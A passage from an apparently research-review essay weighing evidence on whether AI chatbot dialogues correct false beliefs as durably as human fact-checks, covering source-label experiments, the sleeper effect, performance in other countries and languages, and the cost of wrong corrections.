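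The chatbot may have done worse because some participants hardly used it. Most people in the chatbot groups had to leave the survey for a separate website, and 31% sent fewer than three messages. The researchers were right to keep these people in the analysis, since an organisation that offers a chatbot will also have users who barely use it. When they excluded people who had hardly engaged with either format, the immediate effect of prebunking rose from 0.32 to 0.46 points, but the later effect barely changed, at 0.22.

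In the conspiracy experiment described earlier, a dialogue did work better than a static list of facts. There the model could respond to each person's theory, while the election chatbot followed a script about rumours the researchers had chosen. Dialogue may add little when everyone gets the same arguments.

Linegar and colleagues also report that their earlier work found no evidence that prebunking articles written by a model were less effective than those written by people. This comparison is the most relevant one for an organisation that wants a model to draft its articles. However, it does not establish that the two are equally effective, which would require an equivalence test.

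### The same words from a bot or a user

In *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025) showed American parents a mock Reddit discussion in which someone claimed that HPV vaccines cause autoimmune diseases. A reply corrected the claim in the same words each time, but some parents saw it posted by an account called "AI_checker" and others by an ordinary user. A control group saw neither the claim nor a correction.

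On a five-point scale of accuracy, parents averaged 3.53 after seeing the bot's correction, 3.34 after seeing the user's, and 3.26 in the control group. The bot group scored significantly higher than the control group, but the user group did not. The difference between the bot and user groups was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that corrections work better when they come from a bot. Only around half of the parents remembered correctly who had posted the correction, which would make any effect of the label hard to detect.

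Other parents saw the discussion continue with another false claim, that children who aren't sexually active don't need the vaccine. Depending on the group, the bot repeated its first correction, the bot answered the new claim, a user answered it, or no one replied. None of the three replies made beliefs more accurate than no reply did. This is discouraging for corrections in public threads, where someone can always raise another objection. It is weaker evidence about private dialogues, because the parents only watched other people argue and could not ask questions. Tang and colleagues measured beliefs right after the discussion, so their experiment doesn't show how long corrections last.

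### The comparison that is missing

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Last measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett and Tangen | AI dialogue or textbook passage written by a model | Belief in a psychology myth | 2 months | Dialogue ahead by 9.8 points of 100 at first and 8.1 at the end (not significant) |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Chatbot or government material | Intention to vaccinate a child | 45 days | Material ahead by 1.4 to 5.1 points of 100 at first and 2.2 to 2.9 at the end (not significant) |
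| Linegar and colleagues | Chatbot or article, both by a model | Agreement with election rumours | 1–3 weeks | Article ahead by 0.37 points of 10 at first and 0.31 at the end (neither significant) |
| DeVerna and colleagues | ChatGPT 3.5 verdicts or human fact-checks | Discernment between headlines | Same session | Human fact-checks improved it by 18 points; ChatGPT did not |
| Tang and colleagues | Same correction from a bot or a user | Belief in an HPV vaccine myth | Same session | No significant difference |
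| None found | AI dialogue or professional fact-check of the same claim | Belief in the claim | Months | Unknown |

The comparison in the last row would answer the question directly, but no such trial had been found by early December 2026. DeVerna and colleagues used real fact-checks, without a dialogue or a follow-up. Corbett and Tangen included a dialogue and a two-month follow-up, but no fact-check. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*, a field test on the social network X, compared 1,614 notes by a language model with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. It measured how other users rated the notes, which may not match how much the notes changed readers' beliefs.

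Meanwhile, people have started using chatbots as fact-checkers before the evidence is available. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted nearly 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025.

Researchers could run the missing trial with existing methods. They could recruit people who believe a claim that a fact-checking organisation has already covered, randomly assign them to read the published article, discuss the claim with a language model or have an unrelated chat, and ask all three groups about the claim again after two months. If answers varied as much as they did in the misconceptions experiment, detecting a 5-point difference between the article and the dialogue would take about 500 returning participants in each group, roughly five times as many as Corbett and Tangen had.

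## How much depends on who seems to be speaking

Even if a trial found that the effect of an AI dialogue lasts longer than that of a fact-check of the same claim, it would not show why. One possible cause is the evidence and arguments that the model supplies. Another is the apparent source, since people may accept a correction more readily if they think a machine is neutral or knows more than a person. The exchange itself may also matter, because people defend their belief and get an answer. If people changed their minds because they trusted machines, a fact-checking organisation could not match the lasting effect by writing better articles or hiring staff to talk to readers.

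### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate these causes by changing one feature of the conspiracy dialogue at a time. In the first of their two experiments, 1,290 American adults talked with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Some had the standard dialogue and the others had one of seven variations, five of which appear below. The last column adjusts for people's starting beliefs, and a negative number means the variation worked less well than the standard dialogue.

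| Version of the dialogue | Fall in belief (points of 100) | Difference from standard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | |
| Model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 | 0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 | 2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 | 0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Researchers disclose that the AI will try to persuade | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
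| Model persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse. The model told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked them to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. No group in this experiment had an irrelevant chat for comparison. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points after such a chat, so the stories and emotional appeals may themselves have lowered belief by only 2 or 3 points.

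The remaining two variations tested the way belief was measured. The sentence that participants rated often included their own evidence, so a lower rating might mean they had stopped believing the evidence but still believed the theory. When the researchers left the evidence out of the sentence, belief still fell by 13.3 points. It also fell, by 10.3 points, when participants gave their first rating before explaining their reasons.

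Removing the facts also removed the cited sources and the direct rebuttals of what each person had written, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. The researchers separately analyzed the messages and found that belief fell further when the model's first reply contained more factual rebuttal or cited more experts and credible sources. Rapport and storytelling had no measurable association with belief change. Citations make the effects of content and source harder to separate, because someone who distrusts a chatbot may still trust the engineering institute it cites.

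The other findings of "no difference" are less conclusive than they sound, because each comparison had a good chance of detecting a loss only if it was at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. Based on the intervals, halving the replies is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than 1.5 points, but disclosing the persuasive aim could have reduced it by 6. All these ratings came straight after the conversation, so they help explain the initial effect but can't show what makes it last.

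### What the exchange adds

In the second experiment, with 903 Americans and the newer model GPT-5.2, one group received a single message tailored to their belief and could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a dialogue. After adjusting for starting beliefs and the irrelevant chat, the researchers estimated that the single message kept 79% of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Being able to reply may therefore add nothing or account for up to two fifths of the effect. About 5% of the dialogue group dropped out, compared with fewer than 1% of the single-message group. Counting the dropouts' beliefs as unchanged reduces the dialogue's lead to 2.2 points.

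This helps anyone who wants a person to check corrections before readers see them. An editor can approve a single message before sending it, but can't approve every reply in a live conversation. People might still remember a correction better if they write replies, but only a follow-up could test that.

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tried the opposite approach in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*. Their chatbot asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and what doubts they had, but offered no facts. Two other groups had no chatbot. One wrote down their reasons for believing, and the other wrote down their doubts. Belief fell significantly in all three groups, with no significant differences between them.

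That seems to contradict the result for dialogues without facts, but the experiment had no untreated group. The researchers chose theories that people had rated at least 6 out of 10, so some or all of the fall could be regression to the mean. A fourth group wrote down their doubts about everyday statements, such as the claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief in those fell by about as much. If questioning did cause the change, it also weakened beliefs unrelated to conspiracies, and that would not improve discernment.

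A friendly conversational style can make false information more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people each asked a chatbot one health question and received a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the answers more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. A small warning icon did not reduce their trust in the chatbot. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the information.

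The participants chose their question from a list, so many probably had no strong view of the answer. Style may matter less to people who have already given reasons for a belief and can compare the reply with those reasons. In an experiment with such people, described below, a more human tone made no detectable difference.

### The same words under different labels

Psychologists have documented both algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and algorithm aversion, in which they judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that people are often more sceptical of a text when it is labelled as AI-written. In one study it covers, participants were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they did not know which was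 which.

Three experiments have tested such labels on corrections by presenting the same model as either a machine or a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", though GPT-4o wrote all the replies. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other claims that most experts reject, and neither the label nor a more human tone made a significant difference. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in words that implied a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The label may therefore have convinced too few people to show its full effect.

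In *Artificial Influence?*, Natasha Goel and her co-authors presented ChatGPT under three labels to 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief. The labels were ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, and another survey participant who disagreed. Across all the labels, 29% of people switched to the accurate belief. The expert label worked better than the participant label, but the ChatGPT label did not. People who thought of AI as objective and knowledgeable did not respond more strongly to the ChatGPT label.

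Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 reduced belief more when it was presented as a human than as an AI. Their 554 British and American participants had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. The model argued with them either as an AI or as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with an irrelevant chat, belief fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and 13.8 under the human ones, a difference of 5.9 points (2.6 to 9.2). The researchers had predicted that the AI label would help. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI.

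The true difference may be smaller, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that they were talking to a human. About 180 people remained in that group. The AI-label group lost nobody for this reason, and people who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If the 87 had changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, including them would have reduced the difference to about 4 points. If they had not changed their minds at all, the difference would have been less than 2 points.

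Ballot and colleagues think their result differs from Boissin and colleagues' because health matters more to people personally and because the public has become warier of chatbots. Their deception was also more elaborate, with backstories, delayed replies and spelling mistakes. However, none of the three experiments found that the AI label gave a correction an advantage, so it is unlikely that the conspiracy dialogues worked mainly because people deferred to a machine.

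Labels also made little difference to ordinary fact-checks. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury ran three experiments with 3,978 participants and labeled the fact-checks as human or AI-assisted. Those labeled AI-assisted still improved discernment, even among people who did not already view AI positively.

Dialogues with AI have a somewhat larger effect on people who trust AI more. *Just the Facts* combined its second experiment with the two from 2024, giving a total of 2,594 participants who had rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale. The dialogue's effect was about 2.1 points larger for each extra point of trust. For two people three points apart on the trust scale, the effect would differ by about 6 points, nearly half of the average effect. Still, people well below average in trust changed their belief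 by 10.7 points more than the control group. Trust was not randomly assigned, so people who trust AI may also be more open to changing their minds for other reasons.

An author label may matter more for a poor argument than for a correction with solid evidence. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated the logic of comments that contained fallacies. Among those who remembered the label correctly, the average rating was 3.35 for comments labeled as human-written and 2.48 for those labeled as AI-written. The human label apparently made the bad reasoning look better.

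### Would a human with the same evidence do as well?

*Just the Facts* concludes that humans might be about as effective as language models if they could supply comparable evidence. The argument is stronger for a correction's initial effect than for how long it lasts.

1. The evidence in a dialogue produces most of its effect.
2. The same evidence works equally well whether people think it comes from a person or a machine.
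3. A person can supply that evidence and fit it to what the believer has said.
4. Corrections with the same evidence and the same initial effect last equally long.

There is good support for the idea that evidence matters in changing conspiracy beliefs, since removing the evidence took away most of the effect and removing the conversation did not. This is less certain for decisions such as vaccination, where a person's reasons may not rest on a factual mistake.

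The label experiments don't fully support the claim that the source makes no difference, and most of the differences they found favoured the human label, which would help a human corrector. The differences also seem modest. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which a credible source increased attitude change by about 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations just after a message. The dialogue in *Just the Facts* had an effect of 0.88 standard deviations compared with an irrelevant chat.

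Supplying the evidence is much harder for a person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models argue for positions on ten British policy issues in typed conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still changed attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then coached the debaters by letting them practise against the AI, review their earlier conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching reduced the gap but did not close it.

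The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. The AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI's advantage therefore came from supplying a lot of information quickly, and some of it could be wrong.

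This seems to conflict with the finding that shorter replies worked just as well against conspiracy theories. But the shorter replies in *Just the Facts* still contained about 18 claims per conversation, compared with 26 in the standard version. If persuasion always falls by the same amount for a given proportional cut in claims, the debating results imply a loss of about 1.5 points, which is just within the interval for that experiment. A few well-chosen facts may also be more persuasive against a single false claim than in an argument over policy.

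Speed matters much less to a fact-checker who writes for publication and can spend days on one article. The single-message result also suggests that a good tailored text doesn't need a live exchange. A human with the same evidence could probably match a chatbot for one reader, but each reader's reasons would need a new text, and no organisation has the staff to write thousands of them.

#### Does the same evidence last as long?

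None of the label experiments included a follow-up, but Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). That left 14% of the AI's original effect and 5% of the humans'.

These figures don't show that persuasion by an AI fades more slowly. If the humans had also kept 14% of their initial effect, they would have had about 1 point left, which is well within their interval. The AI's remaining effect was 1.5 points larger (0.5 to 2.4), but its larger initial effect could explain that. The experiment measured political attitudes, not false beliefs, and the AI usually gave people more information than the humans did. It therefore doesn't show whether the same evidence would have an equally lasting effect coming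 from an AI or a human.

The follow-up does add to the evidence that effects fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect had halved every 20 to 24 days, the rate implied by the earlier study of political conversations, far less than 1% of it would have remained after ten months.

### Audiences that distrust the messenger

A human fact-checker with excellent evidence may still fail to persuade people who regard fact-checkers as political opponents. Chae and Tewksbury found that Republicans sometimes saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew that AI had played a role in it, so an AI label could make such readers less resistant. But they may see less bias without changing their beliefs, and a chatbot keeps this advantage only as long as people think it is neutral.

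In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether a language model is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a misconception about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had each discuss it with GPT-4.1. Beforehand, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of the warning added facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

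Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% smaller drop (16% to 40%). Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning and 22% did with the strongest one. People who had read this warning wrote more and argued more, so they had not lost interest in the conversation.

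The warning may have removed more than 28% of the correction's effect, because the experiment had no comparison group that had an irrelevant chat. If regression to the mean caused 0.2 points of the fall, the warning removed 34% of the real effect. Either way, most of the effect remained. Some of this loss could also occur without a warning, because unwarned Republicans were more likely than unwarned Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

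Years of hostility towards fact-checkers may reduce trust in a correction more than one paragraph about a chatbot does. But Ballot and colleagues' vaccine-sceptical participants still responded better to a supposed journalist, student or social worker than to an AI, and it made no difference which human label was used. People who distrust institutions may still listen to an individual, and none of the three dialogue experiments used the name of a fact-checking organisation. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that their result does not mean the source never matters, and that they plan to test sources people distrust.

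Goel (2025) warns in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that AI corrections could lose influence if public trust in AI declines, as has happened to experts in polarised debates. Organisations would then be tempted to put human names on text written by a model.

### After people forget who said it

All these label effects come from ratings taken within minutes, and they may change once people forget who was speaking. When a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time, psychologists call it the sleeper effect. The idea dates from the Second World War, when researchers compared American soldiers who had seen an army propaganda film with soldiers who had not. The two groups' opinions differed more after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that people remember the arguments but forget the source, or stop connecting the two.

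The sleeper effect is real but unreliable. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, call it notoriously difficult to obtain or replicate. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the studies and found that it was strongest when the arguments were persuasive, the audience was able and motivated to think about them, and people learned of the source's poor credibility after the message. They also describe a weaker form, the relative sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source loses its influence more slowly than the same message from a trusted source.

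The weaker form could make chatbot corrections look more durable than they are. Ballot and colleagues measured an effect of 13.8 points under a human label and 7.9 under an AI label. Suppose that the evidence alone would produce an effect of 10 points, that half of this remains after two months, and that the labels no longer matter by then. Both groups would have 5 points left, which is 36% of the initial effect for the supposed human and 63% for the AI. The AI's correction would seem to last longer only because its initial effect was smaller.

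Dialogues meet some of the conditions for a sleeper effect, since they contain strong arguments and hold people's attention. But participants usually learn before the conversation starts that they are talking to an AI, and Pratkanis and colleagues mostly found the effect when the discrediting information came at the end. Distrust from the start may change how people read each argument, and later forgetting that the source was an AI would not undo that.

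The source can also become more important with time. Albarracín and Kumkale (2016) found that weak messages from credible sources gained influence when people had paid attention to the source and not to the arguments. This might happen when someone skims a fact-check and remembers only that a respected organisation rejected the claim.

The same process can work against any correction, whether a chatbot or a human fact-checker wrote it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* treats a warning on a false news story as the discrediting information, which arrives after people have taken in the story. As the link between the warning and the story weakens, the story may seem true again. The correction whose evidence people remembered better would have the advantage.

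Nobody knows how quickly a label's influence on corrections disappears. *The continued influence effect and situation models* included a 45-minute delay in its experiment, in the expectation that immediate effects of source credibility would wear off by then. If that is right, the label will hardly matter after two months.

Following up with participants in the existing label experiments would be difficult because the experiments relied on deception. Ballot and colleagues told everyone the truth at the end, so participants contacted again would know that the journalist had been a chatbot. Researchers could avoid this problem by using only true labels. If a model drafts a correction and a fact-checker edits and approves it, researchers could tell one group about the model's part and another about the fact-checker's. Neither group would need a debriefing, and the researchers could ask both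 about the claim two months later.

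## Whether chatbot results carry over to other countries and languages

Most of what researchers know about AI dialogues comes from American adults who took part online, normally in English. That is true of the original conspiracy experiments, *Just the Facts*, the dialogues about the Trump and Kirk shootings, and the antisemitism experiment by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues. Teams based elsewhere also tend to recruit Americans. Ballot and colleagues work in the Netherlands and Germany but studied Americans and Britons. Zhang, Cheung and Cheng (2025), a team in Hong Kong, did the same in *Tailored Dialogues with Large Language Models to Counter Health Misconceptions*. The trial comparing chatbots with HPV leaflets also included Canadians.

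### Trials in Asia and Europe

The closest thing to a test of whether chatbot results carry over is a trial in the United States, India and Singapore, *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026). About 2,200 participants saw genuine photographs with false captions, such as a picture of Singapore's president with Volodymyr Zelensky and a caption about a visit by New Zealand's prime minister. Some participants talked with a chatbot running on Meta's Llama 3.1, which asked them about the picture, its source and the evidence before giving a verdict. Others read an explanation, received only links to sources, or got no correction.

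The chatbot improved discernment by 0.097 standard deviations at first. The explanation improved it by 0.042 and the links by 0.019, but neither effect was statistically significant. The conspiracy dialogue in *Just the Facts* had about nine times the chatbot's effect. Nationality cannot explain most of that gap, because several hundred participants in the chatbot study were American, and such a large effect among them would have been unmistakable. More likely reasons are that the researchers in the chatbot study chose the claims, many participants had never believed them, and the chatbot followed a script.

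A week later, discernment on a five-point scale had fallen by 0.10 points more in the chatbot group than in the control group, exceeding the initial benefit of about 0.07 points. The p-value of 0.09 implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.22 to 0.02, so the benefit may have survived or turned into a disadvantage. Many of the follow-up questions used new pictures, which test whether people had learned to check images more than how long a particular correction lasts. The paper also describes the debriefing in two ways. In one description, the researchers withheld it until after the second survey. In the other, they gave everyone the correct captions at the end of each survey, which would by itself have narrowed the gap between the groups.

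Jaidka and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries in how the effect changed over the week, but their conclusion that decay did not vary by country is too strong. They estimate that the main follow-up test within each country had only a 24–41% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so the study could have missed quite large national differences.

The best evidence from outside English-speaking countries comes from China. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province. The final analysis included 2,671 parents of unvaccinated girls. For two weeks, parents in half of the classes could use a GPT-4 chatbot through the messaging app WeChat. By the end, 7.1% of them had vaccinated their daughter or made an appointment, compared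 with 1.8% of the parents who received only the usual local health promotion. Most of these parents had only made an appointment. Official records showed that 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the control group had received the vaccine.

Parents with access to the chatbot also got better at spotting rumours, by 0.32 points on a four-item test (0.21 to 0.43). Their confidence in the vaccine and their willingness to have their daughters vaccinated did not rise significantly compared with the control group. Some of the benefit may have come from the reminders that researchers sent every four days with a link to the chatbot. No group received a leaflet with the same reminders, so the trial does not show that a Chinese chatbot would work better than the kind of material that did as well as chatbots in the English-language HPV trial. The last survey took place at the end of the two weeks,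 so the trial does not show whether the gains lasted. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), an earlier version of the paper on the English-language trial, mentions two other Chinese chatbot trials, on pneumococcal vaccination and HIV self-testing, that found improvements in behaviour.

Results on climate change vary even without a clear difference in nationality. *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* describes an experiment in which 1,947 people, among them Republicans and Democrats, had named a reservation about climate change or climate action. A dialogue reduced their conviction in it, and roughly 35–40% of the effect remained after a month. Researchers at the University of Queensland in Australia found effects on climate sceptics that were small, inconsistent and likely to shrink over time, according to Scimex's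 *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*

heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* reports that chatbots changed political preferences in experiments before elections in Poland, Britain and the United States, some by about 10 percentage points. The experiments did not measure false beliefs. No trial of a corrective dialogue in Africa or Latin America had been found by early December 2026.

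### Whether the model gets the claim right

Where no trial exists, the best anyone can do is ask what made the American dialogues work and whether the same conditions hold elsewhere. Suppose a voice message in Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, is circulating in a town in northern Nigeria. It warns that the local clinic has been giving children expired measles vaccine. No newspaper, broadcaster or fact-checker has covered the claim.

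A model has to understand a claim before it can correct it. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, where people wrote in English, about 9% of those who reached the stage where the model summarised their belief said the summary was inaccurate. Misunderstandings are likely to be more common in languages with little text for models to learn from. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that Google's open models Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 scored up to about 99% on tests of linguistic ability in the best-supported languages. In the least-supported languages, every model family scored between 60% and 69%, where guessing would give 50%.

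*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested two small open models by giving them claims together with the correct evidence. Most of the claims were false, so the scores mainly show how often a model recognised false claims.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 58% |
| German | 71% | 64% |
| Greek | 25% | 47% |
| Romanian | 18% | 34% |

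When the researchers corrupted the evidence, accuracy fell in every language and the gap between well-supported and poorly supported languages widened. The best current chatbots are far more capable than these two models and would surely do better in Greek and Romanian. But an organisation with little money may well choose a small model that it can run itself, and it could then get results like those in the table.

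Larger models have also shown gaps between languages. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) found significant differences when they tested five models, including GPT-4o, on 61,514 claims. GPT-4o was the most accurate but declined to classify 43% of the claims. Declining is safer than guessing, but it leaves the person without a correction.

A chatbot's accuracy in a language depends on the quality of what people publish in it as well as the quantity. The Social Science Research Council reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested leading Western chatbots on news topics in seven languages. The chatbots failed in 55% of cases in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in English and 34% in French. They did better in French than in English, even though English has more training text. NewsGuard blames the Russian and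 Chinese results on low-quality sources and state-controlled narratives.

Translation may help. The review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) reports that models often check claims more accurately when the prompt is translated into English, even if the claim involves sources in another language. Someone could transcribe the Hausa message, translate it and give it to a strong model. The model would then probably have a good deal of information about measles vaccine but none about the clinic.

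### Whether there is local evidence to find

A model with web search can use published fact-checks only if they exist and it can find them. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) tested how well models match a new claim to an existing fact-check. Most models did worse when the claim was not in English or was in a language with little training data.

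There is no published evidence to check the clinic rumour against. Costello and colleagues faced a similar shortage of evidence just after the attempt on Donald Trump's life, and the dialogue had about half its usual effect. That event, unlike the rumour, had reporters from around the world working on it.

Here the model can explain how clinics store vaccine and why they track expiry dates. It cannot establish whether this clinic followed those practices, and the rumour might be true. Someone has to ring the clinic, ask for the batch numbers and talk to the health authority before the model has any evidence to supply quickly.

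Fact-checkers can learn of such rumours through WhatsApp tiplines, which are numbers people can forward doubtful messages to. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) describes Indian organisations that use them to receive claims and send back fact-checks, with a focus on rural users. Once a researcher at an organisation such as Dubawa had an answer from the clinic, a chatbot could give it to thousands of people and respond to their follow-up questions.

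### Trust in AI, and getting people to use it

In *Suspicious of AI?*, Chinese participants had more positive attitudes to AI than American ones and were less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about it. The researchers attribute this to fewer worries about privacy. Such differences between countries may matter less than they seem to, since chatbot dialogues still worked well on Americans with little trust in AI. If the same held between countries, a public that trusted AI somewhat less than Americans do would still get most of the benefit. But that finding comes from comparing individuals within one country, and distrust across a whole society could have other effects, such as keeping people from using the chatbot at all.

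People outside the United States and China will often talk to a foreign model. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate with GPT-4o, labelled as either an American or a Chinese company's model. Before the conversation, participants trusted the intentions of the supposedly Chinese model less, but they changed their minds about as much under either label, and equivalence tests largely supported the absence of a difference. The topics were government surveillance and whether social media makes people stupid, and nobody warned participants that the model might be manipulating them.

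An explicit accusation of bias can weaken a chatbot's correction more than a foreign name does. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest warning about political bias weakened the correction and made people less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again. A government or preacher who tells Nigerians that a chatbot serves foreign interests could have a similar effect, but nobody has tested this.

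Access may be the larger obstacle. In the Chinese trial, Hou and colleagues could confirm that 81% of the parents offered the chatbot had used it. The share was nearly as high in rural counties as in Shanghai, although some rural parents had trouble logging in or connecting. But teachers had recruited the parents, who also received regular reminders. People who received the Hausa rumour as a voice message may not want to type, or may not be able to read a long answer, so a text chatbot like those in the American experiments might never reach them.

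### Whose evidence counts, and who may question a belief

An argument that persuades Americans may rely on an institution that means little to people in other countries. Hou and colleagues avoided this problem by building their chatbot on expert-checked information from Chinese health authorities. Parents could consult an "expert" version that gave detailed answers with references, a warmer "nurse" version, or both. Those who used the nurse were about twice as likely to arrange vaccination as those who used only the expert. However, parents chose which version to use, and those who tried both may have been keener to begin with.

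Fact-checks from abroad can work. For the two vaccine myths tested in all ten countries, Porter and colleagues used translated articles or videos from the American organisation PolitiFact. The effect of the mRNA vaccine fact-check was statistically indistinguishable from that of fact-checks of local claims. This is reassuring for claims about biology. In the clinic's case, a statement from the World Health Organization would not address the issue, and a nurse whom people know could probably do more to settle it than any citation.

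People also have to be willing to discuss the matter with a machine. Ballot and colleagues found that participants felt the conversation threatened their freedom and self-image slightly more when they knew their partner was an AI. They had recruited only people with some experience of chatbots, and resistance could be stronger among people without it. But people may find it easier to talk privately with a machine when the subject is embarrassing. Hou and colleagues write that conservative norms make it hard to talk openly about sexual health in China, yet the parents who used their chatbot asked it a median of 12 questions.

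A rumour that everyone in the family believes may be harder to give up. *Just the Facts* tested this among Americans by asking how many of the people close to them shared their conspiracy belief. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the dialogue still lowered belief by 7.3 points more than an irrelevant chat. The estimated effect was 6.5 points smaller for people whose whole circle agreed than for those whose circle did not, but the interval runs from 19 points smaller to 6 points larger. The effect could be even smaller where doubting a relative's warning has worse social consequences than it does in the United States.

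### What the human results justify

Human fact-checks lowered false beliefs in nearly every country where researchers tested them, and the effect varied fairly little between countries. The reason to expect the same of chatbots is that people everywhere seem to respond to good evidence, and evidence also produces most of the effect of an AI dialogue. The results from China and the three-country trial are at least compatible with this.

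The argument against generalising from the human studies is that they held constant the things most likely to go wrong with a chatbot. Porter and colleagues chose countries that had fact-checking organisations and claims that those organisations had already checked. Their participants therefore always received a correction that a person had researched, in a language they understood. The similar results across countries show that people react alike to a sound correction, but the studies did not measure how often a model would produce one.

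Suppose that a sound correction lowers belief in a false claim by 10 points in both the United States and northern Nigeria. The model gives a sound correction in 90% of English conversations and 50% of Hausa ones, and its other replies have no effect. Average belief then falls by 9 points in the United States and 5 in northern Nigeria, even though people in both places are equally open to evidence. If the other replies misled people, the gap would be wider.

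Chatbot results are less likely to carry over for claims like the clinic rumour than for a worldwide myth that a capable model can discuss in a major language. An agency dealing with such a myth can reasonably expect a dialogue to lower belief at first. It has much less reason to expect the effect to last two months, because that result comes from one American experiment.

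## What happens when the correction is wrong

A correction that lasts two months is helpful only if it is right. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a real safety warning is a hoax, that person may ignore the warning for just as long. A fact-checker or chatbot is truth-tracking if it makes people more likely to believe true claims and less likely to believe false ones.

How accurate a corrector has to be depends on how much its mistakes cost. Suppose that a share p of its verdicts are right, that each right verdict brings a lasting benefit b, and that each wrong one does a lasting harm h. The average effect of a verdict is pb − (1 − p)h, which is positive only if

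p / (1 − p) > h / b

The left side is the number of right verdicts for every wrong one, which is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. So a corrector with 75% accuracy does more good than harm only if a wrong verdict does less than three times as much harm as a right one does good. The table counts the benefit of one right verdict as 1.

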